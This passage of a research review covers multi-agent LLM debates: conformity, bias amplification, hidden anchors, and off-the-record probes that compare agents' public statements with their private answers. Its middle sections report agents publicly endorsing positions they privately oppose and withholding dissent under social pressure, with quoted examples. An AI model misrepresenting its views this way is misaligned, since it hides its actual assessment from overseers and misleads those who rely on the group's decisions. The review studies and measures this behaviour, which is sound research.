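These results appear to conflict with the earlier finding that large groups of Llama or GPT-4o agents fail to agree. The agents in that experiment saw everyone's current choice, whereas players in the naming game saw only the choices of their own recent partners. Even in the naming game, large Llama groups did not agree on "old" versus "young" or "less" versus "more".

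Flint and colleagues also ran a version in which agents gave short reasons for the words they chose. Groups of neutral agents still developed a preference, and this preference still grew with group size. The researchers have not yet established whether reversals occur in this version, which is closer to a debate. They tested only groups of identical models.

### Noise and mixed groups

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, looked for the same kind of amplification in the debate procedure of Du and colleagues. In one task, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended investments. In another, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of replies, one from each model. At low temperatures, which make output less random, slight initial biases grew into biased agreement within one or two rounds. The investment groups concentrated on American shares, and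 the GPT-3.5 judges favoured replies by GPT-3.5. At higher temperatures, the groups were less biased and performed better on both tasks.

Okawa explains this with a formula much like that of De Marzo and colleagues. The outcome depends on the ratio of conformity to noise, which is the strength of the pull from each peer, multiplied by the number of peers an agent sees and divided by the temperature. When this ratio is well below 1, agents largely keep to their own leanings, and when it is well above 1, the group tends to align. For example, if agents choose A 55% of the time when their peers are evenly split, a large group of them settles at about 60% on A when the ratio is 0.5, 81% when it is 1, and 98% when it is 2.

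For an infinitely large group, the formula predicts a sharp change at a ratio of about 1. Debates usually have three to ten agents, and in groups of that size the change is gradual. Okawa found this gradual change in controlled tests where agents chose between the letters O and I, or assigned tasks to "Jane" or "John".

Temperature may matter less than these tests suggest. De Marzo and colleagues found no significant differences between temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and Flint and colleagues found the same patterns at every temperature they tried. Okawa's tests used higher temperatures, up to 1.5 in the first experiments and 1.7 in a later one, which may explain why noise had a larger effect.

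Mixing models weakened the agreement. Okawa ran debates among three copies of the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek V3) and among one agent of each. On a scale from −1 (all agents on one option) to 1 (all on the other), the final result ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones as Okawa varied a bias towards one option. Some models respond more strongly than others to the same majority, so fewer of them switch at the same point. Mixing temperatures in a group of identical models also reduced bias and improved performance on the investment and judging tasks.

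An observer can therefore learn more from a mixed group than from copies of one model. A mixed group is less likely to move from a slight leaning to a unanimous answer, and if it stays divided, the final answers show some of the differences between its members.

### Predicting a community from its first opinions

The largest of these studies, *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), tested formulas of this kind in a harder setting, where agents exchanged written reasons. It ran more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents and eight rounds of messages. The agents either answered two-option competition mathematics problems or said whether they agreed with political statements. Each political agent had a profile based on a real person, and each mathematics agent had seen the solution to a different problem. Each agent's prompt separated messages from friendly and unfriendly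 connections.

El and colleagues sampled each agent's vote five times per round, counting one option as 1 and the other as −1, and took the average as that agent's opinion. They describe three regimes. In indifference, most agents split their own votes almost evenly. In polarization, agents vote consistently but form two camps. In consensus, they vote consistently for the same side. Averaging everyone's votes cannot distinguish indifference from polarization, because both give a result near zero. The researchers therefore also averaged the squares of the agents' opinions, which gives 0.04 if every agent votes 3–2 and 1 if every agent votes 5–0.

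Most communities began nearly indifferent and became more decided as they talked, ending mostly in consensus or polarization. For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, a clear initial majority weakened into a split or lost to the other side in up to 11–12% of cases. On the mathematics problems, majorities changed from incorrect to correct more often than the reverse. On the political statements, three of the four models tended to drift toward the political right, so a community's final majority could differ from its majority before discussion.

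To predict these changes, El and colleagues estimated the chance that an agent picks a given option in the next round as

σ(pull from connected agents + own leaning),

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The pull depends on the current answers of the agent's connections, with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly ones. Friendly connections had a much stronger effect, which helps explain why consensus became more common from round to round. On the mathematics problems, friendly peers with the right answer also pulled harder than friendly peers with the wrong one.

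The fitted formula predicted agents' later answers with 61% to 77% accuracy, given only their first opinions, the profiles, the question and the network. This score gives equal weight to agents that change and agents that stay, and to both options, so guessing would score 50%. A baseline that assumes every agent keeps its first opinion scored 53% to 65%. In a test with 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the formula scored 70% on political statements and 67% on mathematics, so it also works for newer models and mixed groups.

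El and colleagues ran every community four times with the same agents, network and question, and the runs often ended differently, so even complete knowledge of the starting conditions would not make each outcome predictable. The formula was better at predicting how common each type of outcome would be across many communities, with an average error of about three percentage points for mathematics and five for politics.

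### From the end state back to the start

Many different sets of first opinions can lead to the same agreement, so a formula that accurately predicts how a discussion ends may still leave those opinions uncertain when only the final answer is known. An observer can, however, run the formula on every possible set of first opinions and keep those that lead to the observed result.

The rules above give very different answers when used this way. The table assumes a large group and an observer who considers every starting share for A equally likely.

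| How agents respond | Group settles on | Starting shares for A that lead there | Chance that a given agent began with the winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows the majority of three peers | A | Above 50% | 75% |
| Majority pull of 2 and bias of 0.2 towards A | A | Above 29% | 64% |
| Majority pull of 2 and bias of 0.2 towards A | B | Below 29% | 86% |
| Each mismatch pushes agents towards B | B | Any below 100% | 50% |

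If agents have a bias towards A, agreement on B is stronger evidence of their first answers than agreement on A, because the group reaches B only if those answers heavily favoured it. But agreement on B would mislead an observer about the agents' bias. If each mismatch between answers instead pushes agents towards B, agreement on B reveals little about their first answers, since the group would have ended there from almost any start. An observer who sees only the agreement cannot tell which of these rules produced it.

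Longer discussions can also erase evidence of the start. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, had pairs of agents with opposing personas discuss subjective choices for ten rounds. They modelled the chance that the two agree at turn t as

p(t) = π + (p₀ − π)λᵗ,

where p₀ is 1 if they agreed at the start and 0 if not, π is the long-run rate of agreement, and λ is 1 minus the chances of moving from agreement to disagreement and back. If an agreeing pair has a 10% chance of falling out at each turn and a disagreeing pair has a 30% chance of coming together, π is 75% and λ is 0.6. After ten turns, a pair that began in agreement and a pair that began in disagreement each have about a 75% chance of agreeing.

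Averaged over many conversations, the formula came within about seven percentage points of the actual rates for three small open models. Simhi and colleagues analysed only pairs that began in disagreement, so they did not test directly whether pairs that began in agreement end up at the same rate. The formula also covers only whether two agents agree, not which option they agree on.

Answers from the intermediate rounds contain information that the final answers do not. Okawa estimated each model's bias and conformity from how groups changed from one round to the next, and El and colleagues fitted their formula to the same kind of data.

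## Public statements compared with private answers

Agents in a debate give most of their observable answers in front of their peers. The simplest way to find out whether an agent conceded only in public is to ask it again in a separate request, giving it the discussion so far and promising that the others will not see its reply.

If an agent gives the majority's answer in public and a different one in private, the private answer may be the one it would have given without peers. If it gives the majority's answer both times, it may have started with that answer or moved to it during the debate.

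### Compliance and acceptance

Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, in which a person goes along with a group without being convinced, from private acceptance, in which the person comes to share the group's view. Some of the students who yielded in Asch's experiment only complied, while others came closer to acceptance.

In the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran studied a kind of compliance called preference falsification, in which people misstate what they want because they expect to suffer for telling the truth. If many people do this, a policy can seem popular even though most of them oppose it, and none of them can tell how many others oppose it too. Kuran used this idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

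Kuran's idea assumes a person who has a preference and hides it. A researcher studying a language model has only two outputs, which the model produced under different instructions about who would read them. An agent "withholds" an answer when it gives the majority's answer in public but its last private answer differs. It "internalizes" the majority's answer when its private answer also changes to match. Both terms describe outputs, so an agent can withhold an answer in this sense whether or not the model believes anything.

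### An off-the-record channel

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when disagreement is socially risky. It uses three scenarios, each played by two agents running the same model. In one, an early-career researcher and a senior co-author decide whether to submit a manuscript now or wait for more experiments. In another, two committee members decide whether to promote a candidate. In the third, two coalition members decide whether to endorse a climate bill with weak enforcement. The two roles in each scenario come with reasons to favor opposite choices. For example, the early-career researcher has reasons to submit, and the senior co-author has reasons to wait.

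Each conversation had five rounds. At every turn, the agent filled in a private survey, made a private statement, filled in a public survey, and then made a public statement. Only the public statement entered the shared history. The other agent never saw the private replies, and the agent that wrote them did not see them again.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues ran each scenario in five versions. One had no added context. Two gave the targeted agent a social reason to agree with its counterpart, one based on a past event and the other on a future one. In the manuscript scenario, for instance, the senior co-author had once praised the junior one in front of influential researchers, or would soon lead the junior one's tenure committee. The last two versions strengthened the position the targeted agent's role already favoured. No prompt told the agents to agree, persuade anyone or reach a consensus.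 With ten models and five repeats of each version, there were 750 runs.

Without added context, the targeted agent's public and private decisions differed in 2.8% of turns. When the context gave agreement a social advantage, they differed in 39.9%. When it strengthened the agent's own position, they differed in only 0.5%, so extra background alone does not produce the gap. The counterpart's public and private decisions differed in less than 3% of turns under every condition.

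The rate ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over the two versions with social pressure. The results for the future-event version show that a low rate does not always mean a model resisted.

| Model | Agreed with counterpart in public | Agreed in private | Public and private answers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 7% | 91% |
| Grok 4 | 77% | 7% | 71% |
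| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 27% | 9% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33% | 33% | 0% |

Without social pressure, all of these models except Flash-Lite agreed with the counterpart in at most about 1% of turns, in public or in private. Flash-Lite agreed in 11% to 12%. Under pressure, Flash-Lite's public and private answers never differed. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in private in about three-quarters of the turns in which it agreed in public. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always agreed in public and rarely in private. Asking privately would therefore reveal most of the dissent missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro's public statements, but none of Flash-Lite's.

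The private replies seldom contradicted the public ones outright. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues removed the stated decisions from the replies and had a classifier compare the remaining text. It labelled 19% of the targeted agent's pairs of replies as contradictory under social pressure, compared with 2% at baseline. It labelled 65% as neutral in both conditions. In all five rounds, one DeepSeek V3.2 agent endorsed the climate bill in public and opposed it in private. Both sets of replies mentioned the bill's weak enforcement, which the agent treated publicly as something to fix later and privately as a reason to refuse.

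In another run, a Flash-Lite agent on the promotion committee opposed the candidate at first, then publicly supported the candidate from the second round on. It still opposed the candidate in private, and by the last round it explained that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence".

Private answers can also be unstable. One GPT-OSS-120B agent in the manuscript scenario went from delaying to submitting and back to delaying, giving the same decision in public and in private each time. Its public and private decisions differed only in the fifth round, when it again chose to submit in private. A researcher who asked in private after the fourth round would have found no disagreement.

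### Is the private answer another performance?

The private answer depends on a prompt, just as the public one does. Stories about a junior employee, a powerful colleague and a confidential conversation often include a private reservation. A model that has learned to continue such stories could produce one here without having any steady view of the manuscript, in which case both its public and private answers would be role-play.

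The promise of confidentiality cannot by itself explain why private decisions differed from public ones, because the private requests included the same promise in every version of the experiment, and the decisions almost never differed without social pressure. But the promise may produce a difference only when the story also gives the character something to hide, and the experiment cannot distinguish that effect from a preference the agent has but does not state publicly.

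Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues describe the off-the-record replies as a comparison between outputs, "not a privileged readout of belief". They also avoid attributing human motives to the models, and use "objective" only for a pattern in what the agents write.

The private answers have some predictive value, even if we make no claim about belief. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro's private decisions were close to those it gave in the same role with no pressure, so they were a fair guide to what it would have answered if agreeing had brought no advantage. They were a worse guide for GPT-5.4, whose private agreement rose from zero to a third of turns in the future-event version.

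These statements and answers all come from models in assigned roles. The early-career researcher's private wish to submit comes partly from a role description that mentions the value of publishing quickly. A role can also create private reservations. In the climate scenario, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent playing the coalition's chair privately admitted that its proposed compromise was "weaker than I've made it sound publicly". No added context pressured the chair to agree with anyone, so this reservation seems to come from the duty to argue for a position. To learn what the model tends to answer outside the role, a researcher would have to ask it the same question without assigning a role.

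A single small difference between a public and a private reply is weak evidence that a model is withholding its view. Even at baseline, the targeted agent's public and private scores differed on 36% of survey items, because the model answered each survey in a separate request. Under social pressure the share rose to 54%, but the two scores were on opposite sides of neutral in only 7% of pairs.

### When withheld answers keep a group wrong

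When an agent withholds an objection, its peers cannot respond to it, so withholding affects the rest of the group as well as the observer. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this effect mathematically. The model includes only whether each agent's private answer and public statement are correct.

In each round, an agent sees the latest statements of several peers. If most of them match its private answer, it states that answer. If most contradict it, the agent withholds its private answer with probability c and states the majority's answer instead. An agent that withholds also adopts the majority's answer in private with probability a, the internalization rate.

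An agent that states its own answer reconsiders with a probability equal to ρ times the share of visible statements that contradict that answer. If it reconsiders, it ends on the correct answer with probability r. When all of its peers contradict it, a wrong agent therefore corrects itself at a rate of ρr, and a correct agent switches to a wrong answer at a rate of ρ(1 − r). The net correction rate is the difference, γ = ρ(2r − 1).

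Suppose that nearly the whole group is wrong and only a few agents are privately correct. Each of these few sees only wrong statements. With probability c it withholds, and its private answer then survives with probability 1 − a. With probability 1 − c it speaks up, and its private answer then survives with probability 1 − ρ(1 − r). The overall chance that it stays correct is

c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − ρ(1 − r)).

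An agent that speaks up can also persuade others. If q peers see its statement, that statement makes up 1/q of what each of them sees, so each switches to the correct answer with probability ρr/q. On average, one correct statement wins ρr agents, which adds (1 − c)ρr to the total. Adding the two parts gives the growth factor of the correct minority:

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows if this is above 1, which means that (1 − c)γ, the gain from dissent that agents voice, is larger than ca, the loss through internalization. The two are equal when the withholding rate is

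c* = γ/(γ + a).

For example, let a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, which gives a threshold of 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold 30% of the time, internalization removes 0.15 and open dissent adds 0.42, so the growth factor is 1.27 and the correct minority grows. If they withhold 80% of the time, internalization removes 0.40 and dissent adds only 0.12. The factor is then 0.72, and the correct answer dies out. (Peers respond to a statement one round after an agent makes it, so the actual change is slower than these factors suggest. The threshold itself is unaffected.)

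If agents never internalize what they state, a is zero and the threshold is 1. The correct minority can then grow as long as some of its members speak up, because silent members keep their answers. If reconsidering makes agents wrong at least as often as right, the threshold is zero. The formula requires each agent to see at least three peers, because with only one visible peer a single correct statement is already a majority. It describes groups in which almost everyone is wrong, so a group that starts with enough correct agents can still end on the correct answer above the threshold.

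### A hiring panel with scattered evidence

To estimate these rates in real groups, Mansuri and colleagues needed questions that groups could answer better by discussion than by vote. They used hidden-profile tasks, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. In these tasks, every member knows some facts that favour a wrong option, and each also knows facts that nobody else has. The correct option becomes clear only when members pool what they know.

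Groups of people often fail to pool what their members know. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Consilience* that groups spend more time on facts that several members already know than on facts that only one member holds, so discussion tends to reinforce the first impression. They also describe HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks that require language models to pool information in this way. In tests of 15 models, groups often agreed on a wrong answer even though their members together had enough information to find the right one.

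In Mansuri and colleagues' main task, five agents on a hiring panel compare two candidates, and the stronger candidate is the one with more positive findings. All five agents receive a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also hold three private findings, two for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they see four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. A few informed agents instead hold four private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they see five for the stronger and four for the weaker. With no informed agents, the panel's pooled findings favour the stronger candidate by 11 to 8, and each informed agent adds two more for the stronger candidate.

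Mansuri and colleagues ran 120 tasks on each of nine models, with zero to three informed agents in each task. The agents first answered alone and then discussed for three rounds. In each round, an agent published a recommendation and could reveal one of its private findings. In a separate request, the researchers gave the agent the same evidence and its peers' latest recommendations, and asked for an answer that was "never shown to anyone on the panel".

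They estimated withholding from rounds in which an agent's previous private answer differed from the one most of its peers had published. For example, if an agent privately preferred Ana in round 1 while most of its peers recommended Ben, and the agent then recommends Ben in round 2, that counts as withholding. If its private answer in round 2 is also Ben, it counts as internalization too. The net correction rate is the rate of changes from wrong to right minus the rate of changes from right to wrong, among agents that faced any dissent. From these counts, they used a Bayesian method to estimate a range of plausible values for each rate and for the threshold, allowing for similarities between rounds of the same task.

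This count of "withholding" includes agents that changed their minds as well as agents that hid their dissent. An agent persuaded by a peer's useful finding also states the majority's answer after privately giving a different one. For models that reason before answering, the revealed evidence and the agent's new private answer both supported the majority in most of the rounds counted as withholding. Private answers stayed opposed to the majority mainly in GPT-4o mini and in groups told to value cohesion.

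### Instructions and reasoning

Each group worked under one of three conditions. In the first, agents were told to give their honest answer and that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". In the second, they received no added instruction. In the third, they were told to avoid friction, to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, and that they would be evaluated on cohesion as well as correctness. The withholding rate rose from the first condition to the third.

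Mansuri and colleagues measured the gain from discussion as the majority's accuracy after discussion minus its accuracy before. The further a group's withholding rate was above its threshold, the smaller the gain, as their model predicts. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnosis tasks, but was unclear on questions that required facts from several documents.

Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where one private clue is enough to rule out an option. They withheld most on the medical tasks, where most private clues are neutral and even the decisive one is weak. Some of the measured withholding may therefore be a reasonable response to weak evidence rather than deference to the group.

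Reasoning did not protect groups. Models that reason by default withheld less often, but their private answers tended to move to the majority along with their public ones. They therefore stayed above their threshold under all three instructions. When Mansuri and colleagues turned reasoning off in five models and set it to its lowest level in Gemini 3.8 Flash, net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six, while internalization fell or stayed about the same. Withholding did not change consistently.

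The reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own answer. GPT-4o mini more often shared enough evidence to settle the question, although it used that evidence less well. An agent can therefore withhold evidence even when its public and private answers match, and asking it privately for only its answer would not reveal this.

Mansuri and colleagues also tested whether withholding causes the smaller gains by replacing agents' public answers before peers saw them, using four models. The gain from discussion almost disappeared when they substituted the visible majority's answer every time. Substituting each agent's private answer raised the gain only for GPT-4o mini. In GPT-5.6 Luna, Ling 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, public and private answers already matched, so asking these three in private would have told an observer almost nothing new, at least in groups with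 no special instruction.

The mathematical model ranks groups better than it predicts their results. Real groups recover from a wrong majority when someone reveals a decisive finding. The model has no such step, so it underestimates how often groups recover. The chance of reconsidering grew in proportion to visible dissent in only a minority of settings. The threshold therefore indicates which settings are riskier, but a group slightly above it may still recover.

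The measured internalization rate also depends on how researchers ask for the private answer. Mansuri and colleagues compared asking for the private and public answers separately with asking for both in a single reply. In the single reply, the private answer had often not yet moved to the majority, so a round that counted as internalization with separate requests counted as withholding without internalization. Weaker models also changed their private answers in rounds with no dissent and no new evidence, so some of their apparent internalization may be the ordinary instability that Hao and colleagues found when they asked agents again.

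### What a private question can recover

These findings limit what an observer can learn by questioning the agents in private only after a debate ends. Suppose 100 agents all state A in public. Half started with A and have kept it. The other half started with B and still hold it privately, but each has a 50% chance in each round of privately switching to A.

After one round, about 25 agents still answer B in private. The other 75 answer A, and 50 of them (67%) started with A. After three rounds, only about 6 agents still answer B. Of the 94 or so that answer A, 53% started with A, barely above the 50% an observer would have guessed without asking. In this example, every agent that answers B in private started with B, but a private answer of A becomes weaker evidence of an agent's starting answer as the debate goes on.

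Once an agent's private answer has changed, asking again cannot show what it first said, however convincingly the researcher promises secrecy. Researchers who want the first answers therefore have to collect them before the agents exchange anything. Asking each agent privately after every round would then show when its answer changed.

Even an agent's first public answer may differ from its private one. In the scenarios of Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, the targeted agent spoke first, before seeing any statement from its counterpart. In that first round, the DeepSeek agent still endorsed the climate bill in public and opposed it in private. The prompt had already described the relationship between the two agents, which was enough to make the answers differ. When agents know in advance who will read their replies, the record of the first round should include a private answer as well as a public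 one.

Recording both public statements and private answers lets an observer separate cases that look the same in the final result. Suppose an agent first answers B in private and later says A in public. If its private answer is still B, it has withheld that answer. If its private answer is now A, it has changed its answer, though the records do not show whether evidence, social pressure or chance was responsible. Telling those causes apart requires a control run without peers, like the one Hao and colleagues used.

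### Private convergence in people and in agents

If agents mainly agreed in public without changing their minds, a group's public positions would converge more than its private ones. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides data for making this comparison in both people and language models. It contains discussions among 2,788 people in the United States, in 697 groups of four, on 107 disputed topics such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each person privately rated their agreement with a statement on a six-point scale. They then had three short conversations, each with a different member of the group, and wrote a public post before each one. Finally, they privately rated their agreement again.

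Chuang and colleagues also created an agent for each participant and gave it the participant's demographic details, initial private opinion and first post. The agents then continued the discussion among themselves. To measure convergence, the researchers calculated the change in the standard deviation of opinions within each group, using GPT-5 mini to place the public posts on the six-point scale. A negative change means that the members' positions moved closer together.

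| Group members | Change in public spread | Change in private spread |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B agents | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Mistral-7B agents | −0.35 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3.5-4B agents | −0.33 | −0.58 |

In the human groups, public and private opinions converged by similar small amounts. The agents' opinions converged more than the people's, and more in private than in public posts. If the agents had only been complying, their public posts would have converged more than their private opinions. In a second test on different topics, private opinions again converged more than public ones in all three models, although the Llama agents' public opinions converged about as much as the people's.

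The public and private figures were measured differently. The same automatic rater scored the public statements at the start and the end, but the private figures begin with a rating that a person chose and end with one that a model chose. If the model avoids the ends of the scale, private opinions would look more alike even if no peer had persuaded it. When Chuang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, the order of the two figures also reversed for the Llama agents, with public spread falling by 0.41 and private spread by 0.27. Because the agents were imitating particular people, their private ratings are not evidence of the models' own dispositions.

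Further training on the human discussions brought most of the agents closer to the human pattern. In the first test, the spread of private answers then fell by only 0.06 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen, though it still fell by 0.22 for Mistral. Language models can therefore talk to each other without their private answers strongly converging.

Chuang and colleagues also removed the initial opinion and first post from the prompts of GPT-4o mini agents. The spread of opinions then fell about twice as much, by 0.57 instead of 0.28 in public and by 0.59 instead of 0.32 in private. Keeping an early answer in the prompt thus seems to hold an agent closer to its initial opinion. An observer who wants to record first answers without this effect has to store them where the agents will not read them again.

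## Estimating hidden leanings from the course of a debate

A researcher needs access to the running debate to question agents in private. Many observers have only a transcript of each agent's answers in each round, but they can still study how those answers changed. If an agent keeps moving towards a position that none of its peers holds, something other than the peers is probably influencing it. A mathematical model of the debate can estimate the position towards which that influence is moving the agent.

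### Opinions as weighted averages

Such models usually treat an opinion as a number, for example the probability that an agent gives to one diagnosis. Researchers first wrote them for groups of people. In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person moves to a weighted average of the group's current opinions:

xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t).

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. Under mild conditions, repeated averaging brings the whole group to one opinion.

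People often go on disagreeing, so Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a pull back to each person's first opinion in 1990:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + (1 − λᵢ)xᵢ(0).

The number λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the person's susceptibility to influence. Suppose two people start at 0.80 and 0.40 and give each other's opinion the same weight as their own. Under DeGroot's rule both move to 0.60. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with a susceptibility of 0.75, they move to 0.65 and 0.55 and stay there.

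Under both rules, opinions stay within the range of the starting opinions. An average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers in it, so under DeGroot's rule the highest opinion in the group can't rise. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule adds only the person's own first opinion to the average, and that opinion is also within the starting range.

Language models can break this limit. In one debate about a patient's symptoms, three copies of Llama-3.1-70B began by giving COVID a probability of about 0.60 and ended at about 0.93, higher than any of their starting estimates.

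### A pull towards an unseen position

That debate comes from Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*. They explain the climb by giving each agent an anchor bᵢ, a position that never appears in the transcript but keeps pulling the agent whatever its peers say. With one visible neighbour j, the update is

xᵢ(k + 1) = xᵢ(k) + α[xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)] + βᵢ[bᵢ − xᵢ(k)],

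where α is the strength of the pull towards the neighbour and βᵢ the strength of the pull towards the anchor. Take an agent at 0.60 whose neighbour is at 0.50, with a peer pull of 0.20, an anchor pull of 0.34 and an anchor at 0.95. The neighbour pulls it down by 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, and the anchor pulls it up by 0.34 × 0.35 = 0.119. The agent's new opinion is about 0.70, above both its own and its neighbour's.

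The hidden-anchor model reduces to DeGroot's rule when βᵢ is zero, and to a form of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule when the anchor is the agent's first opinion. *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion? (2012)* describes the Friedkin–Johnsen model as having a lasting internal opinion that pulls on the opinion a person expresses, and the survey *Opinion Dynamics: A Comprehensive Overview (2025)* defines that inner opinion as fixed and private. Pokharel and Dantu's claim that the classical models leave out an internal belief is therefore true only of the version they compare against. If the inner opinion may differ from the first stated opinion, the Friedkin–Johnsen model is much the same as the hidden-anchor model. Pokharel and Dantu add a way to estimate the inner opinion from a debate between language models.

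To do so, they rewrite the rule so that it gives the change from one round to the next:

change = α(neighbour − own) − β × own + γ, where γ = βb.

The transcript supplies the change, the neighbour's opinion and the agent's own opinion for every round. Least squares, a standard fitting method, finds the values of α, β and γ that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors. Dividing γ by β gives the anchor. In the example, γ is 0.323 and β is 0.34, so the anchor is 0.323/0.34 = 0.95.

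When the anchor pull is weak, a small error in β can change the result of the division a lot. If β is 0.02 and γ is 0.015, the anchor is 0.75. An error of only 0.01 in β would put it at 0.50 or at 1.50, which is impossible for a probability. Pokharel and Dantu replace impossible results with the nearest valid set of probabilities and treat agents with a very small β as unreliable.

### What the end state reveals

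An observer who saw only the last round would have much less to work with. Suppose two agents see each other and have the same α and the same β. Their opinions stop moving when the two pulls on each agent cancel:

α(x₂ − x₁) + β(b₁ − x₁) = 0

α(x₁ − x₂) + β(b₂ − x₂) = 0.

Adding the equations removes the peer terms and leaves x₁ + x₂ = b₁ + b₂, so the average final opinion equals the average anchor. Subtracting the second from the first gives the remaining gap:

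x₁ − x₂ = (b₁ − b₂) × β/(β + 2α).

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the agents' final opinions differ by only a seventh as much as their anchors. For example, anchors of 0.90 and 0.34 for answer A lead to final opinions of 0.66 and 0.58, so both agents answer A even though the second agent's anchor favours B.

An observer who knows α, β and the exact final probabilities can recover both anchors by multiplying the gap by seven, but this also multiplies small errors in the gap by seven. If the agents had rounded their probabilities to the nearest 0.05, they would have reported 0.65 and 0.60, and the observer would have estimated anchors of 0.80 and 0.45. If the observer wrongly assumed that the two pulls were equally strong, the estimates would be 0.74 and 0.50, even with the exact final probabilities. When the transcript records only that each agent answered A, the observer can't calculate the gap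 and so can't use this method.

Both results hold more widely. *Fast Evaluation for Relevant Quantities of Opinion Dynamics (2021)* gives the equality of totals for a standard version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model with any number of people, and *Towards Consensus (2022)* shows that expressed opinions are always a contraction of the inner ones. But the equality depends on the agents having equal anchor pulls. If the first agent's β were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the same anchors would lead to 0.79 and 0.68, and the average would be 0.73 instead of 0.62.

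The starting opinions don't appear in these formulas because the anchors eventually remove their effect, but a short debate ends before that happens. With the same pulls of 0.3 and 0.1, the gap between the agents gets close to its final size within three rounds. The distance between their average opinion and the average anchor shrinks by only 10% per round, so 59% of it remains after five. The final answers of a short debate therefore mix the agents' first answers with their anchors, in unknown proportions.

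The intermediate rounds help to separate peer pull from the agents' anchors. How quickly the agents approach each other is evidence about peer pull, and how far they keep drifting together is evidence about the anchors. Even knowing both the first and last opinions may not be enough to separate the two. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks (2020)* points out that when a group starts in agreement, any set of influence weights fits the data, and that infinitely many sets can lead a DeGroot group to the same consensus.

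### Ninety diagnosis debates

Pokharel and Dantu tested the hidden-anchor model on three open-weight models. In each debate, three copies of one model read a list of symptoms, ranked the five most likely of 42 diseases and gave each a probability. Each copy then revised its answer five times, each time seeing its own previous answer and one neighbour's. Ten cases, each run three times, gave 30 debates per model and 90 in all.

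The probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the starting range in 77% of the Llama debates, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. This gap between models depends on the 0.10 threshold, since about three-quarters of each model's debates passed the range by at least 0.02.

The hidden-anchor model fit the data much better than the classical rules did, but it has many more parameters and would fit better even if the anchors were noise. Pokharel and Dantu therefore fitted each rule to two runs of a case and used it to predict the changes in the third. A score of 1 means the rule predicted every change, and 0 means it did no better than always predicting the average change.

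| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Cases in which the hidden anchor did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

Only the Llama results clearly support the anchor. One case, COVID, scored −9.43 and pulled down the overall score for gpt-oss. The other nine cases average about zero, which is still below the 0.14 that DeGroot's rule reached on them. DeGroot's rule, which has no anchor, did best in seven of the ten gpt-oss cases, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model did best in one. These case-by-case results don't support Pokharel and Dantu's conclusion that gpt-oss is anchored to its own first answers, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

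Llama's result is less secure than its average suggests. For the COVID case, the main comparison gives a held-out score of 0.81, but a separate check gives −0.12. That check starts from the first answers of the unseen run and simulates the rest, so errors build up from round to round, which may explain the lower score.

The design also limits what a good score can show about an individual agent. All three agents in a debate were copies of one model with the same instructions, and the anchors used to predict the third run came from two other runs. Whatever carried over between runs must therefore come from the model, the question and the prompt, not from a particular agent. The Llama score is evidence that copies of Llama tend to move in a predictable direction on a given case, but it doesn't show that one copy privately leaned towards COVID while another leaned towards a cold.

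### How well the data fix an anchor

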